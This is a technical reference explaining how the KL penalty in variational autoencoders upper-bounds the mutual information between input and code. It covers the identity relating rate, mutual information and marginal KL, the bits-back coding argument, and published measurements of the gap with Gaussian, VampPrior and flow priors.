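# KL-divergence penalties as upper bounds on mutual information in variational models

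## Encoders, priors and the measurement of information

A variational autoencoder is a machine-learning model with two neural networks. The encoder turns an input x, such as an image, into a short list of random numbers called the latent code, z, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from z. Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced the model in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, and Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014) independently reached much the same design a few weeks later in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*. Researchers use such models to generate new data, compress data and look for structure in unlabelled data.

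For each input, training penalizes the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch between two probability distributions, from the encoder's output to a reference distribution that the designer chose beforehand. Averaged over inputs, this penalty is an upper bound on how much information the code can carry about the input.

### The model

An ordinary autoencoder sends each input to a single point. The encoder of a variational autoencoder sends it to a cloud of points, a distribution q(z|x), and the code is one random draw from that cloud. In the standard design the cloud is a Gaussian whose coordinates vary independently. The encoder network reads x and outputs two numbers for each coordinate, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. To obtain a code, one draws a noise value ε from the standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1) and computes

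z = μ + σε.

Writing the draw this way keeps the randomness in ε, outside the network, so gradient descent can adjust μ and σ like any other network output. The decoder then takes z and outputs a distribution over inputs, p(x|z). For a black-and-white image, this can be the probability that each pixel is white. For real-valued data, it is usually a Gaussian around a predicted value.

The prior, p(z), is a distribution over codes that does not depend on any input. In the generative model, a code is first drawn from p(z), and then an input is drawn from p(x|z). If this model fits the data, one can generate a plausible new image after training by drawing a code from the prior and decoding it, without using the encoder. Kingma and Welling used a standard Gaussian prior and noted that it has no parameters, so training cannot change it. Some later models learn their priors, but a fixed prior is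 the basic case.

The prior p(z) is easily confused with the aggregated posterior q(z), which is the distribution of codes that the encoder produces over the whole dataset. Encoding a randomly chosen input and recording only z gives one sample from q(z). Training may bring q(z) close to p(z), but the construction does not guarantee that they are equal.

### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

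The entropy of a random quantity measures how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, where the nat is the unit for natural logarithms. With logarithms to base 2, its entropy is exactly 1 bit, so 1 bit is 0.693 nats. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten is easier to predict, and its entropy is only 0.325 nats (0.469 bits).

The KL divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes. It is the average log-ratio of their probabilities, with the average taken under the first:

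KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) ln [q(z) / p(z)].

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p agree. If q is the nine-in-ten coin and p is the fair one, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats. Swapping the coins gives 0.511 nats, so the KL divergence is not a distance in the usual sense. In data compression, KL(q ‖ p) is the average number of extra nats per outcome needed to transmit outcomes from q using an efficient code designed for p instead of one designed for q.

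Mutual information measures how much, on average, knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z),

where H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. Let X be one flip of a fair coin and let the code simply copy it. Uncertainty falls from 0.693 nats to zero, so the mutual information is 0.693 nats, or 1 bit. If the code is instead the flip of some unrelated coin, uncertainty does not fall at all and the mutual information is zero. In between lies a noisy copy that is wrong one time in ten. Seeing such a code leaves 0.325 nats of uncertainty, so it carries 0.368 nats (0.531 bits).

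That figure has already appeared, as the KL divergence from the nine-in-ten coin to the fair one, and the match is no coincidence. For a given input, the noisy copy follows a nine-in-ten distribution; over all inputs, it comes up heads and tails equally often. Mutual information is the average divergence between those two things:

I(X;Z) = average over x of KL(q(z|x) ‖ q(z)).

This form also works for continuous codes, for which the entropy formula above needs more care. Relabeling either quantity in a reversible way does not change their mutual information, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) note in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*. For example, multiplying every code by ten, noise included, leaves it unchanged.

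Higher mutual information between input and code does not always make the code more useful. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017) describe two extremes in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*. A code independent of the input has zero mutual information and is useless, while a code identical to the input has as much as the data contain but achieves nothing, because it only copies the input. Mutual information also does not depend on what the information is about. In a code for handwritten digits, a nat about pen thickness counts as much as a nat about which digit it is.

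### The training objective

The KL penalty did not originally have anything to do with limiting information. The aim was to fit the model by maximum likelihood, that is, to choose the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The probability of one input is

p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz,

an integral over every code that might have produced it. When the decoder is a neural network, this integral has no closed form and no efficient estimator. The true posterior p(z|x), the distribution of codes that could lie behind a given x, is out of reach for the same reason. The encoder q(z|x) serves as an approximation to it.

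Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, give a short derivation of the way round the problem. Since ln p(x) does not involve z, averaging it over codes from the encoder changes nothing. Replace p(x) by p(x,z)/p(z|x), which is the same number, then multiply and divide by q(z|x) inside the logarithm. The logarithm splits into two parts:

ln p(x) = E[ln p(x,z) − ln q(z|x)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)),

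where E denotes the average over codes from q(z|x). The last term cannot be negative, so the first is a lower bound on ln p(x). Statisticians call p(x) the evidence, hence the name evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It falls short of ln p(x) by exactly the divergence between the encoder and the true posterior. Writing p(x,z) as p(x|z)p(z) puts the bound in its most familiar form:

ELBO = E[ln p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

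Two KL divergences have now come up. The divergence to the true posterior is the unknown gap in the likelihood bound, and nobody computes it. The rest of this reference deals with the divergence to the prior, which is a penalty in the objective.

The first term of the ELBO, the reconstruction term, rewards codes from which the decoder assigns high probability to the original input. *Deep generative models with latent variables* (Paige, 2025) shows that with a Gaussian decoder of constant variance, this term amounts to a squared error between the input and its reconstruction. On its own, it favours an encoder that gives every input a well-separated, nearly noiseless code. The KL term instead favours an encoder whose output distribution is close to the prior. Because the prior is the same for every x, the KL penalty is zero only when the encoder ignores its input.

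Alemi and colleagues named the two sides after their counterparts in compression theory. The distortion D is the average of −ln p(x|z) over inputs and their codes. The rate R is the average over inputs of KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)), which is the extra message length needed to transmit codes with a scheme designed for the prior. The ELBO, averaged over the data, is −(D + R).

The 2013 paper already treats the KL term as a regulariser, a part of the objective that discourages overfitting. In its experiments on MNIST handwritten digits and photographs of a face, superfluous latent dimensions did not cause overfitting, which Kingma and Welling attributed to the regularising effect of the bound. That is plausible, but they compared their method with an older training method called wake-sleep, not with the same model without the KL term, so the experiments do not isolate the cause.

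### The penalty for a Gaussian code

With a Gaussian encoder and a standard Gaussian prior, the penalty has an exact formula. In one dimension, the average of ln p(z) under the encoder is −½ ln 2π − ½(μ² + σ²), and the average of ln q(z|x) is −½ ln 2π − ½(1 + ln σ²). Subtracting the first from the second gives

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

For a code with several independent coordinates, one adds up this expression over the coordinates. An encoder that outputs μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 for some input therefore pays ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or 0.818 nats. Of this, 0.5 is the charge for moving the mean away from zero and 0.318 the charge for having less noise than the prior. Some other settings:

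| Mean μ | Standard deviation σ | Penalty in nats | Penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.721 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.318 | 0.459 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.818 | 1.180 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.808 | 2.608 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 3.808 | 5.493 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 4.105 | 5.923 |

The KL penalty grows with the square of the mean, but it grows much more slowly as σ shrinks. Once σ is small, each halving adds about 0.693 nats, or one bit. The penalty still grows without limit as σ approaches zero, and a code with no noise would have an infinite penalty.

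### Why a limit needs both noise and a scale

The KL penalty is infinite for a continuous code z that the input x determines exactly, and so is the mutual information between x and z. If the range of z is divided into n cells of equal probability, x determines which cell z falls in, so the cell alone carries ln n nats of information about x (6.9 nats for a thousand cells, 13.8 for a million). Since z determines the cell, z carries at least as much information about x. This holds for any n, so the mutual information is infinite. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) contains a proof along these lines.

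Goldfeld and Polyanskiy restate a theorem that covers most ordinary neural networks. With continuous inputs and any of several common types of artificial neuron, every hidden layer has infinite mutual information with the input at almost every setting of the weights. This holds even for layers much narrower than the input, because a layer can encode information in arbitrarily fine variations of its outputs. Treating the data as a finite list of n distinct examples makes the mutual information finite, but it is then typically ln n, about 11.0 nats for the 60,000 training images of MNIST, whatever the network has learned.

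Noise changes this by obscuring the fine variations. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) added Gaussian noise to a network's internal representations and analysed the result as a noisy communication channel. The mutual information is then finite and depends on the weights. It falls as the distributions of noisy codes for different inputs overlap more, because a code in the overlap could have come from more than one input.

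Noise is not enough by itself, though. Suppose that the means μ follow a Gaussian with standard deviation s across the dataset, and that the encoder adds noise with standard deviation σ to each. The standard formula for a Gaussian channel gives

I(X;Z) = ½ ln(1 + s²/σ²).

The information in the code depends only on the ratio of the spread of the means, s, to the noise, σ. When s equals σ the code carries 0.347 nats, and when s is a thousand times σ it carries 6.9. If the noise is fixed, a network can multiply all its means by a thousand so that the noise clouds around them no longer overlap. The prior penalizes this because it fixes a scale. With a standard Gaussian prior, spreading the means increases the μ² term of the KL penalty and shrinking the noise increases the −ln σ² term, so the encoder cannot raise the ratio indefinitely without increasing the penalty.

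The logarithmic penalty also explains why the noise remains after training, since reconstruction alone would drive σ towards zero. In *ELBO surgery*, Hoffman and Johnson (2016) rewrite the ELBO so that the entropy of q(z|x) is a separate term. This term keeps the encoder's distribution from collapsing to a point.

So the KL term, which entered the objective as part of a likelihood bound, also limits information. Its weight was exactly one, and Kingma and Welling mention as an advantage that it leaves no regularisation setting to tune, although later models do add a multiplier. Alemi and colleagues write the limit as I(X;Z) ≤ R, where R is the rate. This bound can be very loose or nearly exact. An encoder with s = 1000 and σ = 1 carries 6.9 nats but has a rate of 500,000 nats, while one with s = 1 and σ = 0.001 carries the same 6.9 nats at a rate of 6.9. Hoffman and Johnson asked what a "reasonable"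 value for the KL term would be, and whether a large one is a sign of underfitting, overfitting or neither. Answering these questions requires knowing how tight the bound is for models trained in practice and how it affects the codes they learn.

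## Why the average KL divergence bounds mutual information

The rate R, which is the average KL penalty, and the mutual information I(X;Z) both average over x the KL divergence of the encoder output q(z|x) from a reference distribution. The reference is the prior p(z) for R and the aggregated posterior q(z) for I(X;Z). A few lines of algebra give the exact difference between the two quantities.

### The identity

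Written out in full, the rate is

R = E[ln q(z|x) − ln p(z)],

where E averages over inputs x from the data and then over codes z from q(z|x). Adding and subtracting ln q(z) inside the brackets changes nothing:

R = E[ln q(z|x) − ln q(z)] + E[ln q(z) − ln p(z)].

For a fixed x, the average of ln q(z|x) − ln q(z) over codes is KL(q(z|x) ‖ q(z)), and averaging that over inputs gives I(X;Z). The other bracket, ln q(z) − ln p(z), does not contain x. Its average therefore depends only on the pooled codes, which follow q(z), and equals KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)). Hence

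R = I(X;Z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

The last term, the marginal KL, equals the rate R minus the mutual information I(X;Z). It is never negative, so I(X;Z) ≤ R.

The noisy coin from the previous section illustrates the bound. The code copies a fair coin flip with a one-in-ten chance of error, and it carries 0.368 nats of information about the flip. If the prior gives heads a probability of 0.7, the penalty is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3), or 0.116 nats, when the input is heads, and 0.794 nats when it is tails. The average is 0.455 nats, which is the 0.368 nats of information plus 0.087 nats for the divergence from a fair coin to the 0.7 coin. The bound applies only to the average over inputs. The penalty for heads is well below 0.368 nats, so a low penalty on one input does not show that its code carries little information about that input.

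The proof doesn't use the decoder, so the bound holds at every stage of training, however good the model is. It also limits how much information about the input anything computed from the code can carry. *A Geometric Lens on Physics-Aligned Data Compression* (2026) uses the same add-and-subtract step and combines it with the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. A reconstruction decoded from z therefore carries at most I(X;Z) of information about the input, which is at most R.

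### What the proof needs

The prior must not depend on the input. If it did, it could equal q(z|x) for every x, and the rate would be zero even for a code that reproduced the input in detail. The proof would fail at the step where x drops out of the second bracket. The prior can still be learned from data, as long as the same distribution applies to all inputs.

*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) gives a construction that shows why the prior must not depend on the input being encoded. In a batch of K independently drawn inputs, the prior for each input is the average of the encoder distributions of the other K − 1. Because those inputs are independent of the one being encoded, the resulting rate is, on average, an upper bound on the mutual information. If the average also includes the input's own encoder distribution, the same expression becomes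 a lower bound and can never exceed ln K.

The identity is useful only when its terms are finite. A continuous code without noise has infinite mutual information. A prior that gives zero probability to codes the encoder produces makes both the rate and the marginal KL infinite. The inequality still holds in these cases, but it gives no finite bound, and subtracting the gap from the rate does not recover the mutual information.

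Equality holds when the marginal KL is zero, that is, when the prior equals the aggregated posterior, the distribution of codes pooled over all inputs. This condition is much weaker than posterior collapse, where q(z|x) equals the prior for every input and the code carries no information about the input. A code can satisfy the equality condition and still carry a great deal of information.

### The best possible prior

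Suppose the encoder is fixed and only the prior varies. The mutual information does not involve p(z), so it stays the same, and the rate changes only through the marginal KL. The rate is therefore smallest when p(z) = q(z), and its smallest value is the mutual information:

I(X;Z) = min over p(z) of R.

In *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise*, Brekelmans, Moyer and colleagues (2019) point out that this optimal prior is unique, and that using it also tightens the likelihood bound from −(D + R) to −(D + I(X;Z)). The tighter bound applies to a generative model that draws its codes from q(z) instead of the original prior.

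In practice, the designer searches a limited family of priors. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021) notes that the minimum average KL divergence over such a family still equals the mutual information if the family contains q(z). With zero-mean Gaussian priors in one dimension, the best variance is the average of μ² + σ² over the data. Even with that variance, a gap remains unless the pooled codes follow a zero-mean Gaussian.

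Setting the prior to the aggregated posterior q(z) would close the gap, but Hoffman and Johnson explain that this is impractical. For a dataset with N examples, q(z) is an average of N encoder distributions, so computing it exactly at a single code requires evaluating all N. They add that such a prior might encourage overfitting, and that the designer could no longer use the prior to shape the codes.

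Brekelmans and colleagues avoid the computation by changing the noise. Their code is z = f(x) + S(x)ε, where f and S are network outputs. They build ε from scaled-down encodings of other data points so that it has the same distribution as z. The entropy of the code and the entropy of the noise then cancel, so for a one-dimensional code the mutual information is the average of −ln |S(x)|, and no prior has to be chosen. On black-and-white MNIST digits, their model reached a test value of 88.8 nats for D + I(X;Z), against 89.8 for D + R in a standard variational autoencoder (lower is better). Their model also uses non-Gaussian noise, so the improvement of one nat cannot be attributed to the prior alone.

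### A one-dimensional example

Let x be a standard Gaussian number and let the encoder compute z = ax + noise, where the noise has variance s². The prior is a standard Gaussian. For each input the mean is ax and the variance is s², and the average of (ax)² is a². Putting these into the Gaussian formulas from the previous section gives

R = ½(a² + s² − 1 − ln s²),

I(X;Z) = ½ ln(1 + a²/s²).

The pooled codes follow a Gaussian with mean zero and variance a² + s², so the gap is ½(a² + s² − 1 − ln(a² + s²)). It depends only on the total variance of the code and is zero when that variance is 1.

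| a² | s² | Variance of z | I(X;Z), nats | Rate R, nats | Gap, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.693 | 1.500 | 0.807 |
| 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 1.011 | 0.318 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 0 |

With a² = 0.75 and s² = 0.25, the rate and the mutual information are both 0.693 nats, or 1 bit. The KL divergence still differs between inputs: it is 0.318 nats for x = 0 and 1.818 nats for x = 2. Doubling the code, noise included, gives a² = 3 and s² = 1. A decoder that first halves z would reconstruct x as well as before, and the mutual information is still 0.693 nats, but the rate rises to 1.5 nats. Halving the original code instead also raises the rate, to 1.011 nats.

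An optimiser that starts from the doubled code can cut the rate by 0.807 nats by shrinking everything, without changing how much information the code carries about x. A fall in the KL term during training therefore doesn't show by itself that the encoder has discarded information. The code with a = 0 is pure noise, but it still has a rate of 0.807 nats because its noise is wider than the prior.

### The penalty as a message length

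A concrete coding scheme explains why the rate counts as an extra message length. Hinton and van Camp (1993) presented it in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* and called it the "bits back" argument. They applied it to the noisy weights of a network, which they wanted to describe in few bits so that the network would not overfit. The argument carries over to latent codes as follows.

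1. A sender and a receiver agree on the encoder, the decoder and the prior. The sender has an input x and uses a string of random bits to pick a code z from q(z|x), rounded to a fine grid of width t.
2. The sender transmits z with a scheme designed for the prior. This costs −ln t − ln p(z) nats.
3. The sender transmits whatever the receiver needs to correct the decoder's guess and recover x exactly. On average this costs the distortion D, apart from a constant for the rounding of real-valued data.
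4. The receiver now has x, runs the encoder on it and obtains q(z|x). Knowing both this distribution and the z that came out of it, the receiver can work out which random bits the sender used. Those bits have arrived as well, and they are worth −ln t − ln q(z|x) nats.

Subtracting the nats recovered from the nats used to send z leaves ln q(z|x) − ln p(z), whose average is the rate. The grid width t cancels. In the example with a² = 0.75 and s² = 0.25, sending z on a grid of width 0.001 takes 8.327 nats on average. An average of 7.634 nats is recovered, which leaves a rate of 0.693 nats.

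In coding terms, the identity splits the average net message length into two parts. The first, I(X;Z), is the net length under a scheme designed for the codes that actually occur. The second, the marginal KL, is the extra length from using a scheme designed for the prior. Hinton and van Camp reduced the equivalent extra length for their weights by fitting the mean and variance of the prior during training. They called this "a funny kind of prior" because it depends on the data. They ignored the bits needed to send its two parameters.

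The receiver can recover the bits used to choose z only if it recovers x exactly, because it must rerun the encoder on x. In lossy compression it gets only an approximation of x, so it cannot do this. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* notes that sending z by ordinary entropy coding, which gives likelier codes shorter messages, takes H(Z|X) more bits than the rate, and that no efficient compressor achieves the rate in general. The KL term is therefore a sound measure of information, but it can understate the size of a compressed file.

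### Who stated the bound, and for what purpose

*Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces the coding argument to work by Wallace in 1990, before Hinton and van Camp used it. *Minimizing Description Length in an Unsupervised Neural Network* (Hinton and Zemel, 1996) applies the description-length principle to autoencoders, deriving a training objective that minimizes the information needed to describe the data.

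The origin of the mutual-information bound is less clear. Poole and colleagues attribute it to Barber and Agakov (2003), in *The IM Algorithm*, but that paper contains only a lower bound, obtained with a decoder. Barber and Agakov needed a lower bound because they wanted to maximize the information sent through a noisy channel. A 2021 survey, *On Study of Mutual Information and its Estimation Methods*, credits both the upper and the lower bound to Agakov. Information theorists treat the underlying identity as common knowledge. Yang, Collins and colleagues (2017), in *Beta-Beta Bounds*, call it well known and say it is sometimes called the "golden formula". *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) calls it the "prior comparison identity" and uses it to show that a quantity in its bounds cannot exceed ln K when there are K options to choose from.

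Two deep learning papers from 2016 reached this bound from opposite directions. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) set out to limit information using the information bottleneck, an older proposal by Tishby and colleagues for learning a code that keeps as much information as possible about a label and as little as possible about the input. Computing the mutual information with the input requires q(z), which is intractable for a neural network encoder. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues replaced q(z) with a fixed Gaussian and used the inequality to show that the resulting penalty is an upper bound on the mutual information, dropping the gap because they didn't need it.

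Hoffman and Johnson studied the gap between the KL term and the mutual information because they wanted to know why variational autoencoders fit worse than they might, and they suspected that the prior was the cause. They treated the position n of an example in a dataset of N examples as a random variable and split the KL term into the marginal KL and the information that the code carries about n, which cannot exceed ln N. This split largely answers their question about what a reasonable value for the KL term would be. A large value is not a problem if it consists of information, because the decoder needs that information to reconstruct the input. But a large marginal KL points to a prior that the encoder cannot match, and in principle the marginal KL could be zero with no loss of modelling power.

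A year later, *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi et al.) combined the upper and lower bounds on mutual information to describe the trade-off between rate and distortion.

### A prior that depends on a condition

The requirement that the prior ignore the input can be relaxed, at the price of bounding less. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*, study classifiers and let C be a group computed from the label, for instance the class itself. Each group c has its own prior, p(z|c), and its own pooled distribution of codes, q(z|c). Carrying out the proof within each group and then averaging over groups gives

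E[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|c))] = I(X;Z|C) + E[KL(q(z|c) ‖ p(z|c))].

I(X;Z|C) is the information that the code carries about the input beyond what C provides. If C is the identity of a handwritten digit, this includes slant and pen thickness. The conditional penalty is an upper bound on I(X;Z|C), and the two are equal when each group's prior matches the distribution of that group's codes. If every input forms its own group, the prior can equal q(z|x), which makes the penalty zero for any code.

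The conditional penalty does not limit the information about C itself. Because the encoder sees only x, the total splits exactly:

I(X;Z) = I(Z;C) + I(X;Z|C).

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the split with an input made of two independent fair coin flips, C and N. A code that copies C and a code that copies N each carry 1 bit about the input, so a limit on I(X;Z) restricts both equally, though only the copy of N carries information beyond C. A limit on I(X;Z|C) does not distinguish a code that copies C from a constant code, which carries no information. Their training objective therefore includes both penalties, each with its own multiplier.

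## How far the bound sits above the true mutual information

The bound is loose by the marginal KL, the amount by which the rate exceeds the mutual information. The size of this gap depends on where the inputs come from, and papers use "mutual information" for three different quantities.

### Three quantities with one name

The population information, which I(X;Z) has denoted so far, is the mutual information between the code and a fresh input from the source that produced the data. Alemi and colleagues define it this way and point out that the true distribution of inputs is unknown, so in practice they substitute a large sample.

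The index information is the mutual information between the code and the position n of a training example. It measures how well the code for an image chosen at random from N training images identifies which image it was. Without the code, the uncertainty about n is ln N, so the index information cannot exceed ln N, which is 4.6 nats for 100 examples and 11.0 for 60,000. Hoffman and Johnson measure this quantity.

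The generative information is the mutual information between a code drawn from the prior and the input decoded from it, so it does not depend on the encoder. Alemi and colleagues bound it from above by the average KL divergence from p(x|z) to a fixed distribution over inputs, which is the usual construction with the roles of x and z exchanged. Their lower bound averages ln q(z|x) − ln p(z) over generated pairs, so it depends on how well the encoder recovers the code that produced each input.

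The KL penalty does not limit the generative information. An encoder that outputs the prior for every input has a rate of zero, but a decoder that produces a different image for each code still has positive generative information. The population and generative quantities are equal if the model is perfect, because encoding real inputs then gives the same distribution of input-code pairs as decoding prior samples.

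During training, the penalty is an average over the training set, so the identity from the previous section applies only to that set, and the penalty is an upper bound on the index information. A bound on the population information requires the average penalty over the population. Held-out inputs give an unbiased estimate of that average, but training inputs do not, because the encoder was fitted to them.

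For an encoder chosen without looking at the sample, the same identity relates the index information to the population information. Let q_N(z) be the pooled codes of N random inputs, and let the population's q(z) play the part of the prior. Averaging over samples gives

I(X;Z) = E[index information] + E[KL(q_N(z) ‖ q(z))].

On average, then, the index information is the smaller of the two. The difference reflects how patchy the codes of a finite sample are.

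The difference can be large. If an input consists of ten independent standard Gaussian numbers, each encoded with a² = 0.99 and s² = 0.01 as in the last row of the earlier table, the population information and the rate are both 23.0 nats, so the gap is zero. On a training set of 60,000 such inputs, the index information is at most 11.0 nats, so at least about 12 nats of the same rate counts as marginal KL, even though the prior matches the population's codes exactly.

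### The MNIST measurements

Hoffman and Johnson trained variational autoencoders on 60,000 black-and-white MNIST digits. The encoder and the decoder each had two hidden layers of 500 units, and the prior was a standard Gaussian. All values below are in nats per image, and the distortion is the negative ELBO minus the rate.

| Latent dimensions | −ELBO | Distortion | Rate (average KL) | Index information | Marginal KL | Marginal KL as share of rate |
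|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 129.63 | 122.22 | 7.41 | 7.20 | 0.21 | 3% |
| 10 | 88.95 | 69.78 | 19.17 | 10.82 | 8.35 | 44% |
| 20 | 87.45 | 67.25 | 20.2 | 10.67 | 9.53 | 47% |

With two latent dimensions, the bound is nearly exact. The code leaves 3.8 nats of uncertainty about which training image it came from, equivalent to a random choice among 45 images. With 10 or 20 dimensions, the index information is close to its maximum of 11.0 nats. The remaining uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 1.2 and 1.4 images respectively, so the code identifies almost every training image. In these larger models, nearly half the penalty comes from the mismatch between the training set's pooled codes and the prior.

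If we ignore the encoder's adjustment to the training images, the population information of the 20-dimensional model is between 10.7 and 20.2 nats. This range does not establish that the bound on the population information is also twice too high. Near its ceiling, the index information can reflect little of any added detail in the code. When the code grew from 10 to 20 dimensions, the distortion fell by 2.5 nats, which suggests that the larger code held more detail about each digit, yet the index information fell by 0.15 nats.

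Larger images produce much larger gaps. In *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference*, Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and Mohamed (2018) trained models with 160 latent dimensions on coloured digits, faces and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and found a higher marginal KL for the more complex data. On CIFAR-10 the marginal KL was 44.7 nats with a Bernoulli decoder, which treats pixel values as probabilities of white. It was 256.7 nats with a quantized normal decoder, which adapts a Gaussian to discrete pixel values and reconstructs the images more precisely. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the index information is at most 10.8 nats, or about 4% of the rate in the second model. Replacing the Gaussian encoder with a much more flexible one did not reduce the marginal KL.

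The ln N ceiling inflates these figures too, but Rosca and colleagues have other evidence of a mismatch. They picked codes that are ordinary under the prior but improbable under the distribution of pooled codes, and decoded them. The decoded digits had thickened strokes, and the faces and photographs had strong white backgrounds. Such codes were scattered throughout the prior.

*Distribution Matching Variational AutoEncoder* (2025) attributes this to the penalty acting on each input's code separately, without explicitly constraining the pooled distribution. The penalty does constrain it implicitly, because the marginal KL cannot exceed the rate, but a limit of 20 or 200 nats still allows large holes. A heavier penalty is not an easy remedy, because it tends to make some latent dimensions match the prior for every input, as *Matching aggregate posteriors in the variational autoencoder* (2023)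 warns, and those dimensions then carry no information about the input.

### Estimating the gap

The marginal KL, unlike the rate of a Gaussian code, has no exact formula, because q(z) is a mixture of N Gaussians, one per training example. Hoffman and Johnson estimate it by Monte Carlo. They pick a training example at random, draw a code from its encoder distribution, compute ln q(z) − ln p(z), and average over S such draws. Each draw requires evaluating all N encoder densities at that code, for a total of N × S evaluations. With 60,000 images and 10,000 draws, that is 600 million. Subtracting the result from the rate gives the index information.

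Estimating ln q(z) from a minibatch takes less computation but introduces a bias, because ln q(z) is the logarithm of an average, and the logarithm of a noisy average is too low on average. If a few hundred examples drawn independently of z replace the whole dataset, the marginal KL therefore looks too small and the information too large. If the batch of K includes the example that produced z, the marginal KL instead looks too large and the information too small, and the ln K ceiling from the previous section applies. With K = 128, this estimate for the 20-dimensional MNIST model would give at most 4.85 nats of information instead of 10.67, and at least 15.35 nats of marginal KL instead of 9.53.

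A classifier trained to distinguish encoded inputs from draws of the prior can replace the sum over the dataset, because its odds estimate q(z)/p(z). Rosca and colleagues found that this gave lower values than Monte Carlo on coloured digits and CIFAR-10, even when they trained the classifier to convergence. Part of the shortfall may be the finite-sample effect again, since a classifier that generalises responds to the smooth population distribution rather than to 50,000 separate clouds. But the classifier method also performed poorly in high dimensions in synthetic tests where they knew the true divergence.

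Brekelmans and colleagues cite work by McAllester and Stratos on a more basic limit, the difficulty of estimating mutual information from samples with high confidence. Suppose the source produces M equally likely inputs and the code copies them, so the mutual information is ln M. If M is much larger than N², a sample of N inputs will probably contain no repeats, and it will look the same whether M is a trillion or infinite. Without assumptions about the source, then, no method can certify that the mutual information is much more than 2 ln N nats, which is 22 nats for 60,000 images. Knowing the encoder exactly does not help, because the uncertainty concerns the inputs. An upper bound such as the rate avoids this problem because it needs only an average over inputs.

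### Mixture and flow priors

A prior equal to the pooled codes needs one component per training example, and *Hierarchical VAE with a Diffusion-based VampPrior* (2024) cites the memory this would take for datasets of tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. Tomczak and Welling (2017), in *VAE with a VampPrior*, use K components instead, with K far below N:

p(z) = (1/K) Σ q(z|u_k).

Each u_k is a pseudo-input, an artificial image learned along with the network weights. On MNIST, using 500 pseudo-inputs raised the average test log-likelihood of a model with one layer of latent variables from −88.56 to −85.57 nats, and adding more did not help further. A small K is also meant to prevent overfitting.

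When K is small, the VampPrior's components are too narrow to cover the region that the codes occupy. They have the same widths as encoder outputs, which must be narrow for good reconstruction, and a few hundred of them cannot cover the codes of 60,000 images. In *VampPrior Unleashed*, Stirn, Rajagopal and colleagues (2026) gave each component its own trainable covariance, so that the prior could widen while the encoder outputs stayed narrow. This lowered the marginal KL in all 36 configurations they compared with at least ten components, on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. The rate fell by roughly 0.8 to 1.7 nats, and the distortion fell too, so the lower rate did not come from worse reconstruction. Each marginal KL compares a prior with its own model's pooled codes, so a lower value shows a closer match but not how much information the codes hold.

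A normalizing flow is another way to learn a prior. It passes a Gaussian through a chain of invertible functions, which can produce a complicated distribution whose density remains computable. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On the Necessity and Effectiveness of Learning the Prior of Variational Auto-Encoder*, trained flow priors in three ways. They fitted the flow to the codes of a finished model, leaving its encoder alone; alternated between training the flow and training the rest of the model; or trained all the parts together. The average KL on test images, in nats, was:

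| Dataset | Standard Gaussian prior | Flow fitted afterwards | Flow trained in alternation | Flow trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fixed binarization | 27.52 | 25.3 | 26.4 | 28.54 |
| MNIST, resampled binarization | 25.92 | 24.7 | 25.1 | 26.70 |
| FashionMNIST | 19.96 | 19.0 | 19.4 | 21.31 |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 37.89 | 35.8 | 37.9 | 38.39 |

The results for the flow fitted afterwards are the most useful for judging the bound. The encoder did not change, so the mutual information did not change either, and the whole drop of 1.0 to 2.2 nats is a reduction in marginal KL. Because the drop was measured on test images, it estimates a reduction in the population gap. Mismatch with the Gaussian prior therefore made up at least 5 to 8% of the original rate, and a better flow might remove more. Hoffman and Johnson's 47% is roughly a maximum for the population gap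 in their network. Although the networks differ, the two results together suggest that between a twentieth and a half of the standard penalty on MNIST is excess over the mutual information.

With joint training, the average KL rose. The reconstruction term improved by 5.8 nats on MNIST with fixed binarization, and Xu and colleagues infer that the information rose by more than the marginal KL fell. They did not measure the two parts separately, but the inference fits the better likelihoods and the larger number of latent dimensions in use. A tighter bound can thus come with a larger penalty. More complicated pooled codes are also harder for any prior to match. Alemi and colleagues varied the multiplier on MNIST and attributed their models' poor performance at high rates to weak priors.

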